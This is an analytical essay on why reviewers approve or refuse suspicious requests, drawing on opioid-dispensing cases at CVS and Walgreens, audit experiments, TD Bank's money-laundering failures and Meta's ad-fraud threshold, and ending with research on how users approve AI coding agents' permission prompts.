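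Now suppose corrupt doctors wrote all 20 bad prescriptions. They confirm every one, so the chance that a prescription is bad stays at 20%. The pharmacist has learned nothing, but can now record that the doctor verified the prescription. The pharmacist could easily feel that this settles the matter, particularly with a patient waiting. The confirmation also gives the pharmacist someone else to blame.

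CVS's pharmacy in Lakeport, California, filled 6,521 controlled prescriptions from a family doctor, David Betat, between January 2015 and March 2018, or more than five a day. According to the Justice Department, a pharmacist there told investigators that Betat prescribed "crazy combinations of opioids" and gave inadequate explanations when contacted. Several pharmacists told federal investigators that they were uncomfortable filling his prescriptions. They had an incentive to say this to investigators, but some had also raised concerns in an internal audit in 2016.

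CVS's compliance staff also accepted doctors' explanations too easily, according to the Justice Department. In 2017 they interviewed Gurpreet Bajwa, a doctor in Virginia whose licence the state had once suspended. He blamed the suspension on one patient who had been visiting several doctors, but CVS knew from the suspension order that he had inappropriately prescribed opioids to 13 patients. It let its pharmacists keep filling his prescriptions until June 2018.

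A call can still help if the pharmacist asks the right questions. Asking "Did you write this?" only checks for forgery. A corrupt or careless doctor may answer badly when asked for the diagnosis and why the patient needs this combination of drugs. One Texas doctor, Randall Wade, sometimes cancelled prescriptions when pharmacists called about them. The pharmacist also has to be willing to act on a bad answer, which the staff in Lakeport apparently were not.

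### How pharmacists decide

*Pharmacists’ Opioid Decisions*, an extract in Filter from the sociologist Elizabeth Chiarello's book *Policing Patients* (2024), describes how law enforcement pushes pharmacists to be cautious while employers push them to be fast. A pharmacist who gives opioids to someone misusing or selling them could lose their licence or be arrested. One who refuses a patient in pain could harm the patient and get into trouble with their employer.

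Chiarello found that pharmacists relied heavily on intuition and stereotypes before they had monitoring databases. They were suspicious of people who looked unkempt and of people who were too friendly. A 63-year-old pharmacist near Wichita, Kansas, told her that "the flags just start waving" when a new customer is very chatty. This kind of suspicion is poor evidence of wrongdoing, and acting on it more often would mostly mean turning away more honest people.

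Databases give pharmacists better information, and they seem to take it seriously. Picco, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, surveyed 598 pharmacists in four states. The pharmacists read up to six descriptions of patients and rated how likely they were to supply an opioid, from 0 to 10. The researchers varied the details at random, so they could estimate the effect of each one:

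| Detail in the description | Change in likelihood of supplying |
|---|---|
| Database alert for several prescribers | −3.8 |
| Database alert for a high dose | −2.8 |
| Patient also takes a sedative | −0.5 |
| Patient is unemployed, not employed | −0.4 |
| Dose is 40 mg twice a day, not 10 mg | −0.3 |
| Patient is a regular customer | +0.3 |

An alert about a high dose had about ten times the effect of quadrupling the dose itself. The alert may have given pharmacists extra information, because a database can add up drugs from several prescriptions. But it also gives them an official reason to refuse, and may make a doubt feel more legitimate than their own reading of the prescription does.

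Most alerts don't lead to a refusal. The same pharmacists estimated from memory how often they had refused to supply a drug because of an alert in the past three months. The average was between 14% and 16% in three states and 3.5% in Western Australia, which had introduced its database more recently and didn't require pharmacists to check it. Many of the patients who triggered an alert presumably had a good reason for their prescriptions so, as with the medication alerts that doctors override, the low refusal rate doesn't show that pharmacists were ignoring real problems.

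*Evaluation of Medicine Abuse Trends in Community Pharmacies*, a study in southern Europe, came closer to measuring how often pharmacists refuse when they suspect abuse. It collected pharmacists' reports of suspected medicine abuse. The pharmacists withheld the drug in 78.3% of cases and supplied it in 21.7%. Urban pharmacies supplied it in 18.6% of cases, compared with 35% in rural pharmacies and 46.2% in mountain ones.

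One of the main reasons for supplying the drug was that the pharmacist knew the patient, who lived in the neighbourhood. Knowing the patient could give the pharmacist good reason to drop the suspicion, or it could make refusing more awkward. Some pharmacists realised that a prescription was false only after dispensing the drug, so those cases were failures to notice. The 78.3% may also be too high for suspicious requests as a whole, because pharmacists may be more likely to report cases they handled well.

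Pharmacists who do refuse often avoid saying they doubt the patient. In *Community pharmacists’ experiences in mental illness and addictions care*, pharmacists described turning down early refills by citing regulations, insurance payments or a doctor who wasn't available. One told a patient who wanted a sedative 14 days early that the best she could do was call the doctor on Monday, and the patient still left angry. An impersonal reason spares the patient an accusation, but it often only postpones the decision, which goes back to the doctor who signed the prescription.

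Pharmacists can find it difficult even to talk to patients about risk. For *Using role theory to explore pharmacist role conflict in opioid risks communication*, Thakur and Chewning (2020) interviewed ten pharmacists, nine prescribers, ten adult patients and six people caring for child patients. Most patients wanted to know about the risks of opioids and were comfortable hearing about them from a pharmacist. Prescribers also supported pharmacists discussing these risks, but pharmacists still described barriers to doing so. The study was about explaining risks, and refusing a prescription is presumably harder.

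### Refusals that Walgreens managers questioned

A pharmacist in a large chain has to satisfy a manager as well as a doctor. Chiu, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020*, read 629 documents released in lawsuits involving pharmacy chains, and found 21 that bore directly on how the Walgreens chain dispensed opioids. They included complaints that pharmacists had made to an employee hotline. Several described managers who said that a pharmacist should have filled a prescription they had refused, particularly after a customer complained. When one pharmacist asked her supervisor how to handle opioid prescriptions, he told her she was a pharmacist, "not the C2 police". (C2 drugs are the most tightly controlled ones that doctors can prescribe.)

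From late 2010 to March 2011, the police chief of Oviedo, Florida, sent 16 letters warning Walgreens pharmacists and executives about oxycodone. The letters described more than 120 arrests involving the drug, most of them at two Walgreens pharmacies. Over five months, one Walgreens in the town increased its monthly orders of one strength of oxycodone from 75,300 to 145,300 pills. The average American pharmacy bought about 73,000 oxycodone pills in all of 2011.

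The documents can't show how often managers behaved like this, because they came from lawsuits and Chiu and colleagues were looking for improper practices. Some managers may also have been right that a refusal was a mistake. But the complaints show that some pharmacists noticed a problem, refused, and then came under pressure to change their minds.

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued Walgreens, building on four earlier lawsuits by former employees. According to WBHM's *Walgreens to pay up to $350 million in U.S. opioid settlement*, the government alleged that Walgreens pressured pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly, ignored "substantial evidence" that its stores were filling unlawful ones, and withheld important information about prescribers from its pharmacists.

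Walgreens settled in April 2025 for $300 million, a sum based on its ability to pay. It would owe another $50 million if it was sold, merged or transferred before fiscal year 2032, according to HHS-OIG's *Walgreens agrees to pay up to $350M* (2025). The company also agreed to seven years of compliance measures, including requiring pharmacists to confirm that a controlled prescription is valid before dispensing it (RISE Health, *Walgreens settles US opioid prescription allegations for $300M*). The government moved to dismiss its lawsuit after the settlement, so no court ruled on its claims.

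### "Do not fill"

The Justice Department's case against CVS contains more detail about individual decisions. CVS settled in 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so the claims below are allegations, though many quote the company's own records.

The government claimed that CVS gave pharmacists too little time to do their legal duty. To set staffing levels, CVS timed pharmacists who were meeting its performance targets, without checking whether they were also investigating warning signs. If a pharmacy then filled fewer prescriptions than CVS expected, the company cut the pharmacy's staff hours. A prescription promised in 15 minutes turned yellow on the screen as the deadline approached and red once it had passed. Pharmacists' bonuses depended partly on how many prescriptions they filled. CVS nominally excluded controlled drugs from that count after 2012, but investigating them still left pharmacists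 less time to fill the prescriptions that counted.

Staff made hundreds of complaints about understaffing to the company's ethics line. One district leader admitted that pharmacists would record in the software that they had called a doctor when they hadn't. These records would look like evidence that the pharmacists had resolved their doubts about the prescriptions.

In 2019 CVS introduced software that required pharmacists to call the doctor about extremely high doses and the most dangerous drug combinations. It produced so many alerts that CVS paused it and brought it back without the requirement. Pharmacists then skipped the call more than 80% of the time. Some may have known the patient or called about the same prescription before, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the skipped calls.

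The clearest evidence that people at CVS suspected a problem is in the notes pharmacists left in patients' records. The table gives four examples, and the doctors in all four later pleaded guilty to crimes involving the illegal distribution of drugs.

| Doctor | Pharmacist's instruction | Date | Prescriptions from that doctor CVS later filled for the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Diamond | Cannot fill his opioids | August 2015 | 35 |
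| Robert Ritchea | Do not fill any of his prescriptions | August 2015 | 7 |
| Raymond Kraynak | Do not fill his prescriptions | November 2016 | 19 |
| Gurpreet Bajwa | Don't fill from him | May 2017 | 4 |

Pharmacists wrote these notes before the later prescriptions arrived, but whoever filled those prescriptions may not have written or even read the notes. The government chose the examples to support its case, and the totals may include ordinary medicines.

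Some pharmacists may have kept filling prescriptions to avoid cutting a patient off suddenly. In February 2017 one recorded agreeing to fill a Kraynak prescription "for the last time", and CVS then filled two more for that patient. A pharmacist might reasonably give a patient time to find another doctor, but without a firm end date, that is hard to distinguish from putting off an unpleasant refusal.

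Refusing to fill a prescription often didn't stop the patient from getting the drug. CVS had no system for warning its other pharmacies, and it told individual stores not to keep their own lists of blocked doctors. So a patient could keep trying pharmacies until one filled the prescription, much as an impostor can keep calling a service desk.

Mark Lipetz, a pain doctor in Maui, Hawaii, wrote more than 60% of the prescriptions that a local CVS filled, and he regularly collected and paid for his patients' controlled drugs himself. A part-time pharmacist there got through all five steps from a warning sign to a refusal and turned down several of these prescriptions, but the pharmacist in charge overrode the decision and filled them, citing pressure to keep Lipetz's business.

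CVS agreed in October 2026 to pay $315 million to settle the case. It also agreed to monitor its pharmacies for potentially illegal dispensing and to evaluate doctors suspected of illegal prescribing, according to Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026). Walmart had agreed in August to pay $50 million over similar claims, as the DEA announced in *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

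CVS said it strongly disagreed with the government's claims. *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (Richer, 2026) also quotes the company's 2024 complaint that pharmacists faced "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". The complaint has some merit, because the law requires pharmacists to resolve warning signs but doesn't say how much doubt can remain once they have done so. That is a better defence of a pharmacist who misjudged a difficult case than of a company that kept filling prescriptions after its own staff had repeatedly warned it about the doctor.

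### Patients refused valid prescriptions

A pharmacist who refuses too often can leave a patient in severe pain. Someone who has taken opioids for years may go into withdrawal if the supply suddenly stops. Picco and colleagues warn that monitoring databases in the United States have had unintended consequences, including abrupt discontinuation, refusal of treatment and stigma. In their own study, pharmacists were less willing to supply patients who were unemployed or had depression, so these patients could be affected more than others.

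The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, objects that pharmacists are overriding medical decisions they aren't trained to make. *Investigating pharmacists' refusal to fill valid physician orders* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes an eye doctor in New Jersey who prescribed a cream for rosacea, a skin condition that can lead to inflamed eyelids. A pharmacist refused to fill the prescription because it was "outside the prescriber's specialty". The Justice Department does list prescribing outside a specialty as a warning sign, but for narcotics. If pharmacists applied it to skin creams, almost all the patients they turned away would be honest.

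In 2023, the AMA also adopted a policy that treats pharmacists' "inappropriate inquiries" about the medical reasons for a prescription as interference with the practice of medicine. However, pharmacists may need to ask about those reasons to meet their legal duty. Doctors have a fair complaint if a pharmacy calls about every patient on a high dose. But if pharmacists could only ask whether the doctor had written the prescription, they would catch forgeries but not improper prescriptions that corrupt doctors had written themselves.

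The AMA has an interest in protecting doctors' authority from other professions, and its evidence consists largely of doctors' accounts of individual refusals. In 2025 its delegates asked for a study of the problem and its effect on patients. Until someone measures how many refused prescriptions were valid, we can't say whether American pharmacists refuse too many or too few, and the answer could differ between pharmacies.

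The AMA supports requiring pharmacies either to fill a valid prescription or to refer the patient immediately to another pharmacy that will, and to tell the doctor. This would help a patient whose pharmacist had wrongly refused a valid prescription. It helps less when the pharmacist doubts that the prescription is valid, because sending the patient elsewhere leaves the decision to someone who may know less about the problem.

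Some states have instead limited the reasons a pharmacist can give for refusing. Under a 2024 Minnesota law, a pharmacist can't refuse an opioid prescription solely because the dose exceeds a preset limit. Pharmacists can still refuse if they have other grounds for doubt, so the law mainly protects patients whose only warning sign is the dose. An Illinois law passed in 2025 leaves decisions about chronic pain to the prescriber, but keeps the pharmacist's corresponding responsibility.

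CVS's policy against lists of blocked doctors looks more reasonable from a patient's point of view. The government says CVS chose not to give pharmacists a shared place for notes about doctors because pharmacists might use the notes to justify "automatically refusing a prescription". Even a doctor who sells prescriptions may have some patients who are really in pain, and blocking the doctor cuts them all off at once. Someone would have to help those patients find another doctor, so a block needs careful planning, but that difficulty doesn't justify continuing to fill thousands of suspicious prescriptions.

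Under the threshold formula, whether to refuse a prescription depends heavily on how much harm each mistake would do. If there is a 20% chance that the prescription is bad, refusing it is better only if filling a bad one does more than four times as much harm as refusing a good one. If a call to the doctor lowers the chance to 11%, filling a bad one has to do more than eight times as much harm. It could easily do that much harm if the prescription is for a huge dose and the patient has never taken opioids, because the patient might die. That is less likely if the patient has been stable on the same dose for years.

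Refusals can also make honest patients look more suspicious. A patient turned away by the local pharmacy has to try others, perhaps in another town, where their insurance may not cover the drug, so they pay cash. The next pharmacist sees a stranger who has visited several pharmacies, travelled a long way and is paying cash. All three are standard warning signs, but here they all result from the first refusal. If this pharmacist refuses too, the patient will have to travel even further.

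## What organisations reward and punish

A false alarm usually comes to light sooner than a miss and is easier to blame on one person. A patient who is wrongly turned away knows which pharmacist did it. If a pharmacist fills a bad prescription, several other people may have approved similar ones before anyone discovers the harm, and they share the blame.

When misses go untraced or people share the blame for them, a reviewer has less incentive to refuse suspicious requests, even if nobody intends this. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost the reviewer $20 and a miss cost them $200, so their refusal threshold was 9.1%. Suppose the organisation traces only half of its misses, and three people share the blame for each one it traces. The expected cost of a miss falls to about $33, and the threshold rises to 37.5%. The reviewer would now approve a request they thought had a one-in-three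 chance of being fraudulent.

### Penalties for a justified investigation

Auditors face an extreme version of this problem, because most of the warning signs they investigate have an innocent explanation. Investigating takes time, and according to Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, firms judge auditors largely on whether they keep to their time budgets. An auditor who rightly investigates a warning sign will therefore often go over budget and find nothing wrong.

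In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had supervisors evaluate an auditor who had noticed inconsistent evidence and investigated it. In some cases the investigation uncovered a misstatement, and in others the client had a reasonable explanation. Supervisors gave significantly lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement, even though the decision to investigate was equally justified in both cases.

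Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the gap remained when the auditor had kept the supervisor informed, and even when the supervisor had approved the investigation. So the gap can't be due only to supervisors who see just the result and might reasonably take it as a clue to the auditor's judgement.

Supervisors outside auditing also judge people by results that depend partly on luck. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Players in the two groups had presumably played about equally well, but coaches rated players much lower after narrow losses, and turnover among those players tripled.

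It is less clear that audit supervisors punish auditors who find nothing. The gap in ratings could come from a penalty for finding nothing or a bonus for finding a misstatement. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two experiments with practising auditors. They found the same gap, but concluded that supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement and did not penalise those who didn't, even for going over budget.

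The disagreement matters because misstatements are rare. Suppose 2% of justified investigations find one. If finding nothing carries any penalty, the reward for success has to be more than 49 times as large as the penalty before the auditor gains, on average, from investigating. If there is no penalty, the reward only has to make up for the extra effort. Firms also rank auditors against their peers, so missing out on a bonus can feel like a penalty. But an auditor who investigates and finds nothing falls behind only the colleagues who found a misstatement, not those who ignored the warning sign.

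Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the original result but failed to reduce the gap. Across the two studies, supervisors didn't reward a fruitless investigation even when the auditor had recorded the reason for the overspend in the budget file, or when the client's audit committee was likely to shield the team from the costs.

Brown and Millar (2023) had more success in *A matter of perspective*. They asked some supervisors to think about the staff auditor's experience and challenges, and to make a few notes (Baylor Business Review, *A Mile in Their Shoes*), before giving a rating. These supervisors gave higher ratings than others did to an auditor who had investigated appropriately and found nothing. The exercise takes little effort, but a firm would want to check that it doesn't also raise the ratings of people who investigate carelessly.

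### When a reward backfires

The obvious remedy is to reward justified investigations whatever they find. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this with 112 audit seniors. The seniors read a scenario in which they were new to a client and had already carried out a justified investigation that found nothing. Half read that their supervisor had given them a good evaluation for this work, and half read that the evaluation was middling.

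The auditors then reviewed the client's sales. The financial figures were consistent with the reported growth, but other measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer varied the size of the fall to make the warning sign minor, moderate or severe. They recorded whether the auditors thought the sales account needed further investigation.

The reward backfired by making the auditors who received it less inclined to investigate, because they saw it as a lucky break that was unlikely to happen again. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer describe this attitude as "quit while you're ahead". Greater motivation to be sceptical might have offset the effect, but the reward did not increase that motivation.

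The rewarded auditors also did not become more sceptical as the warning sign became more severe. They recognised that the evidence was increasingly inconsistent with what the client said, but they didn't act on it, and they were less willing to tell their manager about a severe warning sign. Better training in spotting misstatements would do little to help an auditor in this position.

The participants had no history with their fictional supervisor, and people may treat a surprising compliment from a stranger differently from one in a long series. The published version of the research supports this. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report there that auditors became less risk-averse and more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded justified investigations. A firm may therefore get less scepticism if it hands out a single prize for it, but more if its supervisors reward it routinely.

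Rewarding only successful investigations doesn't work as well. In the working-paper version, reliable rewards for finding misstatements did not increase scepticism. About a quarter of the auditors had never found a material misstatement, so such a reward may have seemed unlikely.

Incentives may also affect some parts of scepticism more than others. In *The combined effect of perspective-taking and incentives on professional skepticism* (2021), 177 experienced auditors took the viewpoint of either the client's management or an inspector, with a reward, a penalty or no incentive. Rewards strengthened one benefit of taking another viewpoint more than penalties did. The experiment did not find this difference for gathering more evidence, which is closer to what a reviewer has to do before refusing a request.

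### What TD Bank's branches wrote and what they processed

Between January 2018 and February 2021, a money launderer named Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through branches of TD Bank in five American states. Branch staff knew him as David. He deposited large amounts of cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, in other people's accounts. He then quickly moved the money out by wire transfer or official bank cheque.

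TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a charge set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024). That document's account is therefore more reliable than the government's untested claims against CVS, although prosecutors chose which messages to quote. On 21 July 2020, Sze carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in Manhattan while the account holder sat in the background, and another for $290,000 at a different branch the same day.

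Staff wrote about his network repeatedly while it was still using the bank:

| Date | Who wrote it | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Branch employee, in a formal report | "possible laundering money" |
| July 2020 | Employee who handled these reports | "a thorn in our side" |
| August 2020 | Branch manager, to another manager | "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" |
| Late 2020 | Branch manager, to regional managers | "It is getting out of hand" |
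| November 2020 | Branch employee, in a formal report | "knowing the activity is highly suspicious" |
| February 2021 | Back-office employee, asked how this was not money laundering | "oh it 100% is" |

These messages are much better evidence of suspicion than the general warning at Daiwa, because they concern specific transactions and were written before any investigation by prosecutors. Not all of them came from staff at the counter. But the manager who wrote in late 2020 said his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions, so the people who accepted the cash were suspicious too.

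The bank's policy was for employees to report suspicious activity to a central team through an internal form. Filing the form escalated the concern but didn't stop the deposit. A teller with serious doubts could report them, accept the money and feel that they had done their job. Many didn't report at all, and nobody filed a form about the $372,000 transaction.

Banks also have to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government and name the person who carried them out. TD filed 564 of these reports, covering about $413 million, without identifying Sze. The bank's software filled in the account holder's details automatically, so an employee had to make an extra effort to name Sze.

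### Where the reports went

The team that received the internal reports was understaffed, and each report took a lot of manual work. In August 2020, a senior manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop reporting particular customers unless their behaviour changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several branches received this message about Sze's network. Some employees took it to mean the bank was comfortable with the activity.

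The change made some sense for a team with a backlog, because a tenth report about the same customer may contain little new information. But the branches couldn't see whether anyone was investigating the first nine. Nobody told them that they should stop reporting because of a staff shortage, so the instruction looked like permission to keep serving the customer.

Throughout 2020, the executive responsible for the bank's American anti-money-laundering programme also received regular analyses that listed Sze's network as an extreme outlier. In February, two of its companies had bought $8.5 million of official bank cheques. She said she hadn't read the analyses carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Similarly, some participants in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment were slower to report the seizure because they wrongly believed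 that other people were listening too.

The bank eventually reported the network to the authorities, but its reports left out Sze and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity. It also decided to close some of the accounts. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year, and closing an account took nearly four months on average. Customers could keep using their accounts in the meantime, and accounts linked to Sze's network and another laundering group moved $168 million after the bank had decided to close them.

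### A budget that made warnings expensive

The understaffing was partly deliberate. TD expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge praised themselves for keeping to the budget.

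Each alert from TD Bank's monitoring software created work for an analyst, so fewer alerts saved money. The bank added no new monitoring rules from 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. When executives reviewed the rules for high-risk countries, they approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". From 2018 to early 2024, the software did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions, which made up 74% of the total value.

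In 2011, TD switched off a rule that flagged large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust the rule and turn it back on, but left it off until late 2022. The rule would have produced 271 alerts about business accounts that Sze's network controlled. The alerts might have added little to anyone's suspicion, since branch staff had already noticed Sze, but they could still have helped by creating a record that somebody had to deal with.

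The savings appeared in each year's accounts, but the penalty came more than three and a half years after Sze's network stopped using TD. The bank agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion over its failures, according to American Banker's *TD insider pleads guilty in $3.4M account fraud*, and it now operates under a cap on its American assets.

Customer convenience also mattered. In 2019, TD's own analysts identified a separate scheme in which launderers withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia, and recommended changes to how branches opened accounts. The bank dropped the changes because they would require extra staff and affect the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Some of these customers were presumably honest travellers, and tighter limits would have inconvenienced them.

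### Bribes and ordinary compliance

Five TD employees accepted bribes of between $50 and $2,500 per account to help the Colombian scheme. They opened accounts for people who weren't there and replaced blocked cards. One of them, Oscar Marcel Nunez-Flores, helped to move more than $26 million, according to FDIC OIG's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*. Making refusal easier would not have changed these employees' minds, because they wanted the requests to succeed.

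The employees who handled Sze's deposits are harder to classify. Sze gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards, or about $12 for every $100,000 he moved. He said the cards were meant to keep them processing his transactions, and he pleaded guilty to bribing bank employees. Some recipients may have understood the cards as payment for silence, and others as a tip from a generous customer.

Gift cards don't explain the shrinking budget, the unread analyses, the instruction to stop filing reports, or why branch managers who asked for the deposits to stop got so little help. We can't tell from the charging document whether the people who wrote the worried messages had accepted any cards, so we can't divide the staff neatly into corrupt and merely compliant.

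### Why people keep concerns to themselves

Someone who raises a concern immediately loses time and possibly their manager's goodwill. The organisation gets most of the benefit, and only if somebody acts on the concern. People may therefore stay silent because they fear the consequences or think that speaking up is pointless.

The audit experiments provide some evidence that risk plays a role. The rewarded auditors who did not tell their manager about a severe warning sign had recognised it, and NC State University (2021) attributes their reluctance to wanting to avoid the risks of sceptical action. If supervisors mark down even investigations they have approved themselves, these auditors were right that telling a manager offers limited protection.

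At TD, the futility of reporting seems to have mattered at least as much. Staff who filed reports saw Sze come back with more cash, and the central team then told some of them not to bother. Suppose an employee starts with no idea whether reports work and files ten that have no visible effect. The next report then has a 1 in 12 chance of working under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a short record. If each report takes half an hour, the employee would expect to spend six hours for each one that gets a result.

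People who have given up on formal reports may still joke about the problem with each other, which is safer than reporting it because nobody has to respond. One TD employee asked why "all the really awful ones bank here", and a colleague replied that the bank was convenient, a reference to its slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank".

When staff don't report their suspicions, later decisions also get worse. The central team could not easily tell from transaction records that a stranger was making deposits into other people's accounts, so it relied on branches to report it. When fewer reports arrive, managers may conclude that the problem has gone away. They need another way to check, such as asking a random sample of staff whether they have handled anything suspicious and what they did about it.

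### Meta's 95% threshold

TD had no written standard for how suspicious an employee had to be before turning a customer away. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned advertisers only when its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. The report appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

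Meta charged advertisers more if it suspected them of fraud but they fell below the threshold. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and these "penalty bids" made it harder for the suspects to win. Meta said that tests after it introduced the policy found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But when a suspect still won, the advert ran and Meta earned more from it.

The reviewer in this case is a computer system whose suspicion is recorded before the decision, so hindsight can't distort it. For advertisers with, say, a 90% chance of being fraudulent, the policy set the refusal rate given suspicion at zero, if refusal means a ban. Better fraud detection would help only if it pushed more fraudsters' scores above 95%.

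A threshold of 95% makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as harmful as letting a fraudulent one continue. A ban can ruin a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook. But if 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and each fraudster would take $10,000 from victims, banning all 100 would on average prevent $900,000 of losses and wrongly remove ten honest businesses. The bans would be worthwhile unless they cost each honest business more than $90,000.

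Victims bear most of the losses from fraud, while Meta loses advertising revenue whenever it bans someone, honest or not. Even a correct refusal therefore has a downside for Meta, as it does for a service agent who dreads offending callers.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. A manager noted that revenue lost by blocking scam adverts counted towards this limit, just as revenue lost by blocking harmless ones by mistake did. Meta said that the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

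Large customers also got more chances. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Doubts about guilt can't easily explain the difference, because the evidence against an advertiser with 500 strikes is presumably stronger than the evidence against one with eight.

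Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called an internal estimate that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned adverts "rough and overly-inclusive". He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is encouraging, but user reports are an imperfect measure because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports of scam messages.

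Reuters reported in December 2025 that a special team at Meta had cut banned adverts from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. The company clearly knew how to stop many of these adverts. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

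After the November report, two American senators called for investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At the end of the year, Carrier Management reported Meta's statement that it had set global targets for reducing scams and that user reports had fallen by 50% over the past year. Reuters described internal plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited adverts to 6% by the end of 2026.

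### How much depends on the individual

Incentives don't fully explain how people behave, since people with the same employer and the same incentives can act very differently. At TD, one branch manager pleaded with his superiors to act, other employees processed similar deposits without reporting them, and five took bribes.

The audit experiments can show that incentives matter, but not that they matter more than character, because they change the outcome or the reward and compare average responses. *Performance evaluations in audit firms* found that dysfunctional behaviour was more common where evaluations focus on clients and less common where they focus on quality. But auditors who are keen to please clients may choose to work at firms that value this, which could also explain the association.

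The relative importance of the two also depends on how doubtful the request is. Suppose one reviewer minds a false alarm only a little, at a personal cost of $10, while another minds it a lot, at $40. Their refusal thresholds would be:

| | A miss costs the reviewer $200 | A miss costs the reviewer $33 |
|---|---|---|
| Minds a false alarm a little | 5% | 23% |
| Minds a false alarm a lot | 17% | 55% |

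If a request has a 20% chance of being bad, both reviewers will stop it when a miss costs them $200 and approve it when a miss costs them $33, so the employer's incentives decide the outcome. If the chance is 10% and a miss costs $200, one reviewer will stop the request and the other will approve it. An observer inside that organisation would see the difference between the two reviewers but not the effect of the incentives.

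The TD and Meta cases suggest that incentives explain large failures better than employees' characters do. TD's compliance managers recognised in 2019 that other banks had tightened their rules and that launderers were moving to TD as a result. TD's tellers were probably no less honest than those at other banks. At Meta, the share of banned adverts from China halved and then nearly doubled within about a year, too fast for employees' characters to have changed. But both cases are conspicuous failures, and investigators and journalists write little about organisations where a stubborn employee quietly stopped a fraud despite bad incentives.

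Individual supervisors also create part of the incentives their staff face. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service company varied widely in how they rated employees of similar quality. A survey of audit supervisors described by NC State University found that those who were more sceptical by temperament gave better ratings for justified scepticism that found nothing. Supervisors also rated it more favourably when they expected their own boss to approve. Two junior auditors at the same firm, under the same written policy, can therefore have quite different incentives to speak up.

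## How people approve the actions of AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent on their own computer approve nearly everything it asks to do, even though they have no customer waiting and often no manager who will penalize them for refusing. Most of the research concerns software developers, whose agents edit files and run commands on the developers' machines.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a dense line of code that would check whether the file existed, make the replacement and search for the result. One option was to approve the command and stop being asked about similar ones. To review the request properly, the user would have to work out what the code does and whether the task requires it, probably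 while busy with something else.

Each refusal also delays work that the user wants finished. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who delegate a task to an agent shift from asking "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

Approval prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs, and review the results. A developer who approves a command without reading it may be relying on one of these other checks.

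### The planted command

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the work plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate for commands is weak evidence of how well people review them. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who stops only dangerous commands will approve 99.9%. The gap between the figures for commands and plans is also hard to interpret. Plans are easier to read than code, and a user who rejects one may only be asking for changes before work begins. Users also probably dislike a plan far more often than they face a dangerous command. Still, the 39% figure for plans shows that people are willing to say no to an agent.

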